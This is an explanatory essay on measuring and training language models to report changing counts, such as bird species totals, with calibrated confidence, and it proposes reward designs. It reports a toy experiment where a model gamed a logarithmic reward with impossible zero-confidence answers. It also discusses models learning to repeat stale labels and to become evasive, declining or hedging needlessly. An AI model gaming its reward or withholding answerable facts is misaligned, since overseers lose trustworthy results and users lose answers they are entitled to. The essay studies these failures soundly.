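The standard error of measured coverage is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the true coverage and *n* is the number of independent questions. For 90% coverage and 100 questions, that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a model with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges could easily score between 84% and 96%.

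| Independent questions | Standard error | Likely results if true coverage is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 points | 78% to 100% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

A hundred questions are enough to detect a model whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 65% of the time, but too few to distinguish 90% from 87%. A developer who wants separate results for each of the four reasons needs to apply the table to each group. For example, 400 questions split evenly give 100 per group, with a margin of about six points for each.

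Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one, because a model that gets one wording wrong will usually get the others wrong too. Eighty questions with five wordings each produce 400 answers, but if the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, they carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or roughly 95, independent answers.

Answers that depend on the same list can go out of date together. If a tester writes a hundred questions about the number of species in different bird families, a single eBird update might change many of the answers. It is better to use many separately maintained sources, with only a few questions from each, and to calculate the standard error from the variation between sources.

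## Training models to give such answers

If a test shows that a model states outdated totals as current, its developer can try to correct this with further training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing the behaviour they train for, and both companies' documents cover uncertainty.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives more specific guidance on numbers. It lists outdated information, due to the model's training cutoff or "rapidly changing circumstances", as one cause of uncertainty. If a model is unsure of a number, OpenAI wants it to use words like "about", round the number and, where appropriate, give a range. For example, as answers to the question of how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects 127.

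OpenAI's example about the population of Paraguay is less convincing. The approved answer comes from a web search and gives "approximately 6,972,807" as of January 2025. The rejected answer gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as the current population, and OpenAI comments that this knowledge is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher than the rejected one. Growth could explain the gap only if Paraguay's population had grown by more than 4% a year, which is rare for any country. More likely, the census and the United Nations data behind the newer figure differ on how many people lived there in the first place. A model trained on this example would learn to search, which is right, but it might also learn to mistake a discrepancy between sources for a change over time. It would also learn to give an approximate figure to seven digits, which is too precise.

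OpenAI also discourages needless hedges. It says an answer has "minor issues" if it gives the right MD5 hash of "hello" (a fixed string of characters that a computer calculates from the word) but adds "If I remember correctly". It also says a model should not state its uncertainty as a percentage or a confidence interval unless the user asks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document again in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

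The equivalent for Claude is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", which rules out both false precision and needless hedging. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through "technically true statements". Giving an exact total from 2023 without its date to someone who wants today's number could create such an impression.

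Anthropic allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. By the same reasoning, a model helping someone with the AviList v2025 spreadsheet can write "11,131 species" without mentioning other lists.

The constitution's section on honesty does not mention facts that change. A model that is confident in an outdated total may or may not meet the section's standard of calibration, depending on how one reads it. The model's wording matches its confidence, but Anthropic also wants that confidence to rest on "evidence and sound reasoning", which should include the age of the number.

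Both documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully meet them yet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often several OpenAI models follow the Model Spec. GPT-4o did so on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These scores are weak evidence of how the models handle changing counts, because the test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, an average of fewer than three per rule. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader.

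### Why a confident guess pays

Training can work against these goals. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce plausible falsehoods partly because developers reward guessing. In their account, the errors first arise in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, because the model cannot always distinguish false statements from true ones. The errors persist because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who want good test results end up with models that guess.

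The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then:

expected score of guessing = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

With no penalty, *k* is 0 and the expected score is *p*, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. With a penalty, guessing scores higher on average only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9.

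Most tests have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the eight test mathematics or programming, where a hedge would rarely be useful. But Kalai and colleagues are concerned with how the tests together affect which models look best. They want the makers of established tests to change the scoring, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the old incentive in place.

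In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Right-or-wrong marking reduces these to two levels. If the five outcomes instead score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1 (invented numbers that follow OpenAI's order), a model does best by declining when its chance of being right is below about 38%, hedging between 38% and 71%, and answering without a hedge above 71%. Under right-or-wrong marking, it does best by always answering, and hedging never raises its score.

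### From declining to rounding

Kalai and colleagues address whether a model should answer at all. For a bird count, the best answer from memory is usually a rounded number, but penalizing errors does not by itself teach a model to round.

The table below reuses the earlier invented probabilities. When someone wants the latest eBird total, a model answering from memory has a 5% chance of getting the exact number right and a 98% chance of being right to the nearest thousand. The first two scoring rules treat "about 11,000" as not attempted, as SimpleQA's grader would.

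| Scoring rule | Exact number from memory | "About 11,000" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors lose 1 point | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors lose 1 point, and a correct rounded answer earns half a point | −0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |

The penalty for wrong answers stops the model from guessing, but only partial credit gives it a reason to prefer a useful rounded answer to "I don't know". Even without the penalty, half a point for a correct rounded answer would give "about 11,000" an expected score of 0.49, far more than the exact guess. For this question, accepting coarser answers therefore matters more than punishing wrong ones.

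Partial credit does not have to make models round everything. If, after a lookup, the exact number has a 95% chance of being right and the rounded one has a 99% chance, the expected score under the third rule is 0.90 for the exact number and about 0.49 for the rounded one. Any credit between roughly 0.02 and 0.92 would lead to the same choices in both situations, so a developer does not need to set it precisely.

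Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common kind of training, may also favour exact numbers. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, this rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. People also tend to prefer advisers who give more precise figures, so raters who do not check the eBird list could easily choose "11,017" over "about 11,000".

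### Labels that go out of date

Changing answers also cause a problem when the developer trains on a fixed label, the recorded answer that decides whether the model gets a reward. Suppose someone wrote the question "How many bird species are there?" in early 2023 and recorded eBird's total of 10,906. If a developer still uses that label in 2026, the model gets a reward for 10,906 but not for the newer total of 11,167, and perhaps not for "about 11,000" either.

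The damage could be worse for a model with a search tool. If 30% of the labels for a set of changing counts are out of date, a model that finds every current number can earn at most 70% of the reward, while one that repeats the old numbers can earn all of it. Training would then teach the model to repeat old numbers, and could make it disregard correct search results. No one seems to have measured how often this happens, but developers who train on old question sets are likely to have some outdated labels, since even published benchmarks contain them.

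Developers can remove the changing questions, but then the model gets no practice with them. They can instead store each label with its source and date, as in the test for changing counts, and put a date in the training prompt. The right eBird total is then 10,906 for a prompt dated March 2023 and 11,167 for one dated December 2025. The search results should come from the same date as the prompt, or the model could see a later total and lose points for reporting it.

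### Training on stated confidence

The best-developed remedy for overconfidence trains a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues at MIT introduced one version, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. Under RLCR the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, the reward is:

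reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

Here *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for badly judged probabilities. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a probability *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the answer's true chance of being right. For example, a model that recalls 11,017 with a 5% chance of being right would average −0.72 if it claimed to be 90% sure, and slightly more than zero if it claimed to be 5% sure. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also has a reason to find a better answer.

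The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the squared term, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, because that answer earns exactly 0 while an honest attempt earns a negative reward on average.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment. The model had to predict the next "arm" in a sequence and state its confidence. With the logarithmic score, it soon answered nearly every task with −1, an impossible answer, and stated zero confidence.

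| Penalty used in training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (Brier) | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lower is better in the last two columns, so the useless model has perfect calibration. This is a good reason never to judge such training by calibration alone. The squared penalty's result is also modest. A model that always stated 34% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.23, so on this task the training kept the model answering and made its average confidence accurate, but hardly taught it which of its answers were right. The task is deliberately simple and may not allow much more than that.

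RLCR would not correct an outdated number if the label were outdated too. A model that always answered 10,906 would always be marked right, so it would score best by stating 100% confidence. To teach a model that its figures go out of date, the developer could use labels published a year or two after the model's training data ends. eBird's total changed in each of its last four updates, so a model scored this way on annual checklists would learn to put very little confidence in exact totals from memory.

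The reward also doesn't depend on how informative an answer is. If the marker accepts rounded answers as fully correct, "about 11,000" averages a reward of 0.99² = 0.98 after a lookup, while the exact total averages only 0.95² = 0.90. The model would learn to round even a number it had just read on eBird's website, or to answer "more than a thousand". The reward for questions about changing counts therefore needs to be higher for more precise answers.

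### Training on what readers conclude

A percentage after each answer would suit few conversations, and OpenAI asks its models not to volunteer one. Band and colleagues had earlier developed a method for ordinary prose in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They judge a passage by whether it helps readers make well-calibrated forecasts. In outline, the model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward depends on how good those probabilities are. Paying people to make all the forecasts would be expensive, so the team used cheap substitutes in training and people in the evaluation.

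With the team's new model, readers made forecasts that were better calibrated and similarly or more accurate than with models fine-tuned for factual accuracy by reinforcement learning. The improvement in calibration carried over to scientific questions. The model also made calibrated claims in biographies, which the team had not trained it to write.

This approach suits the bird count because it penalises vague caveats as well as overconfidence. Someone who read only "estimates vary" might put the chance that the next eBird total will exceed 12,000 at 50%. If they had instead read "eBird listed 11,167 in 2025, and recent updates have each added roughly 20 to 130", they would probably say almost zero, which is a much better forecast. Any substitute for the reader has to be realistic, though, because one that already knows the eBird total could forecast well from a poor answer.

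Another possible reward is the faithfulness score, which compares an answer's wording with the model's consistency. This could worsen the problem of stale numbers, because a model can raise its score by becoming more consistent instead of more careful.

### A proposed reward for changing counts

The following reward is a proposal, and nobody seems to have trained a model with it. It has three parts:

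reward = (1 − *S*) + *C* − *H*

For each question, the model writes a 90% range in a separate field, which the software removes before the user sees the answer. *S* is the interval score of that range, calculated on logarithms. *C* is the credit for the visible answer:

- 1 for an exact number that is right on the date in the prompt
- 0.5 for a correctly rounded number, or for an older number that is correct for the list and year the answer names
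- 0 for no number
- −1 for a wrong number

*H* is 0.25 if the model adds a needless hedge to a correct answer about a stable fact, and 0 otherwise. The marker takes the reference number from a file of dated totals.

Here is how the reward would treat several answers to someone who asks for eBird's latest total in December 2025.

| Hidden range | Visible answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 11,167 to 11,167, after a search | "11,167 on eBird's 2025 list" | 2.00 |
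| 11,000 to 11,300 | "About 11,000" | 1.47 |
| 11,000 to 11,300 | "11,017 on eBird's 2023 list" | 1.47 |
| 9,000 to 18,000 | "I don't know" | 0.31 |
| 11,010 to 11,025 | "11,017" | −0.26 |

It seems right to rank looking the number up first, an honest answer from memory second, and stating the stale total as current below declining. If the model had read the AviList v2025 page and was asked about that version, it would lose 0.25 points for hedging with "11,131, though this may have changed".

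The interval score has no upper limit on its penalty, like the logarithmic score that ruined the toy experiment, but it lacks that score's loophole. Under RLCR, the model states its confidence in its own answer, so it can make the forecast easy by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong. With the interval score, the model forecasts eBird's total, which it cannot choose.

The weights are guesses, and the credit would have to vary with the request. "About 11,000" serves a child who wants a rough figure better than 11,167 does, so for that prompt the rounded figure should earn full credit too. Questions with no reference number, such as how many species live on Earth, would need marking by hand, without the range score. The model might also learn to write "about 11,000" for birds without learning anything general about counts that change. A developer could check this by training the model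 on questions about populations and known moons, then testing it on questions about birds.

### Dates and search

Training is expensive, and a developer should first try two cheaper changes. One is to put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A suitable prompt might read:

> Today is 15 December 2025. Your training data ends in September 2024. Before giving a count that changes, search for the latest figure. If you can't search, round the number or give its date.

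Such a prompt takes minutes to write and is easy to correct. It can help a model that was trained on the newer fact but tends to give the older one. But it cannot supply a total published after training. Models also do not reliably work out what a date implies, so the example above gives the training cutoff and tells the model what to do.

Dates in prompts complicate testing. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, is titled "OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations". A model that knows the date may answer the same question differently on different days, which causes problems for a tester with a fixed answer key. The model should do this when the question asks for a changing count, so the tester should record the date and use the reference answer for that day.

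The second change is to give the model a search tool, which can supply the current number when a dated prompt or training on old figures can't. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4's remaining errors came mostly from how it used the search results, which training could improve. Training also helps when a company builds a product on a model and provides neither a date nor search. No study seems to have compared all three methods on changing counts, but a prompt and a search tool take little time or money to test, so it makes sense to train only for the errors that remain with both in place.

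### The risk of evasive models

Training models to admit uncertainty could make them evasive. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, for example, a model should decline any question it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. On 100 questions that it has an 80% chance of getting right, it would withhold about 80 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones. Most people would rather have the answers if the questions were trivial ones about birds.

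Users seem to dislike excessive caution. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said the new version had fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. This is only weak evidence for the objection, because OpenAI published no figures with the announcement and did not say that training on uncertainty had caused the caveats. In Guo and Wolfe's test, GPT-5.3 Instant followed OpenAI's Model Spec on 84% of prompts overall, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant, though the two models differ in many ways besides their use of caveats.

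Training on a narrow rule may also make a model evasive. In Anthropic's experience, training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. The company worries that a rigid rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to add a warning to every count might have a similar effect, and the model might start adding warnings to boiling points and the dates of battles. This is a reason to train on varied examples, including many in which the best answer is a number without a warning.

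How evasive a model becomes also depends on what the developer rewards. RLCR gives no advantage to declining, because an honest answer with any chance of being right has a positive average reward. Partial credit for coarser answers also gives a model a better option than declining. When Yona and colleagues had a model fall back on coarser answers, it declined far fewer questions than when they allowed it to say "I don't know", although their method involved no training.

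Anthropic uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. "About 11,000" does not fit that description because it commits the model to a number that could turn out to be wrong, whereas "estimates vary" commits it to almost nothing. A developer can check how training has affected a model by measuring, before and after, the share of changing questions to which it gives a usable number and its needless hedging rate on stable questions. If the first falls or the second rises, training has made the model more evasive, even if its calibration has improved.
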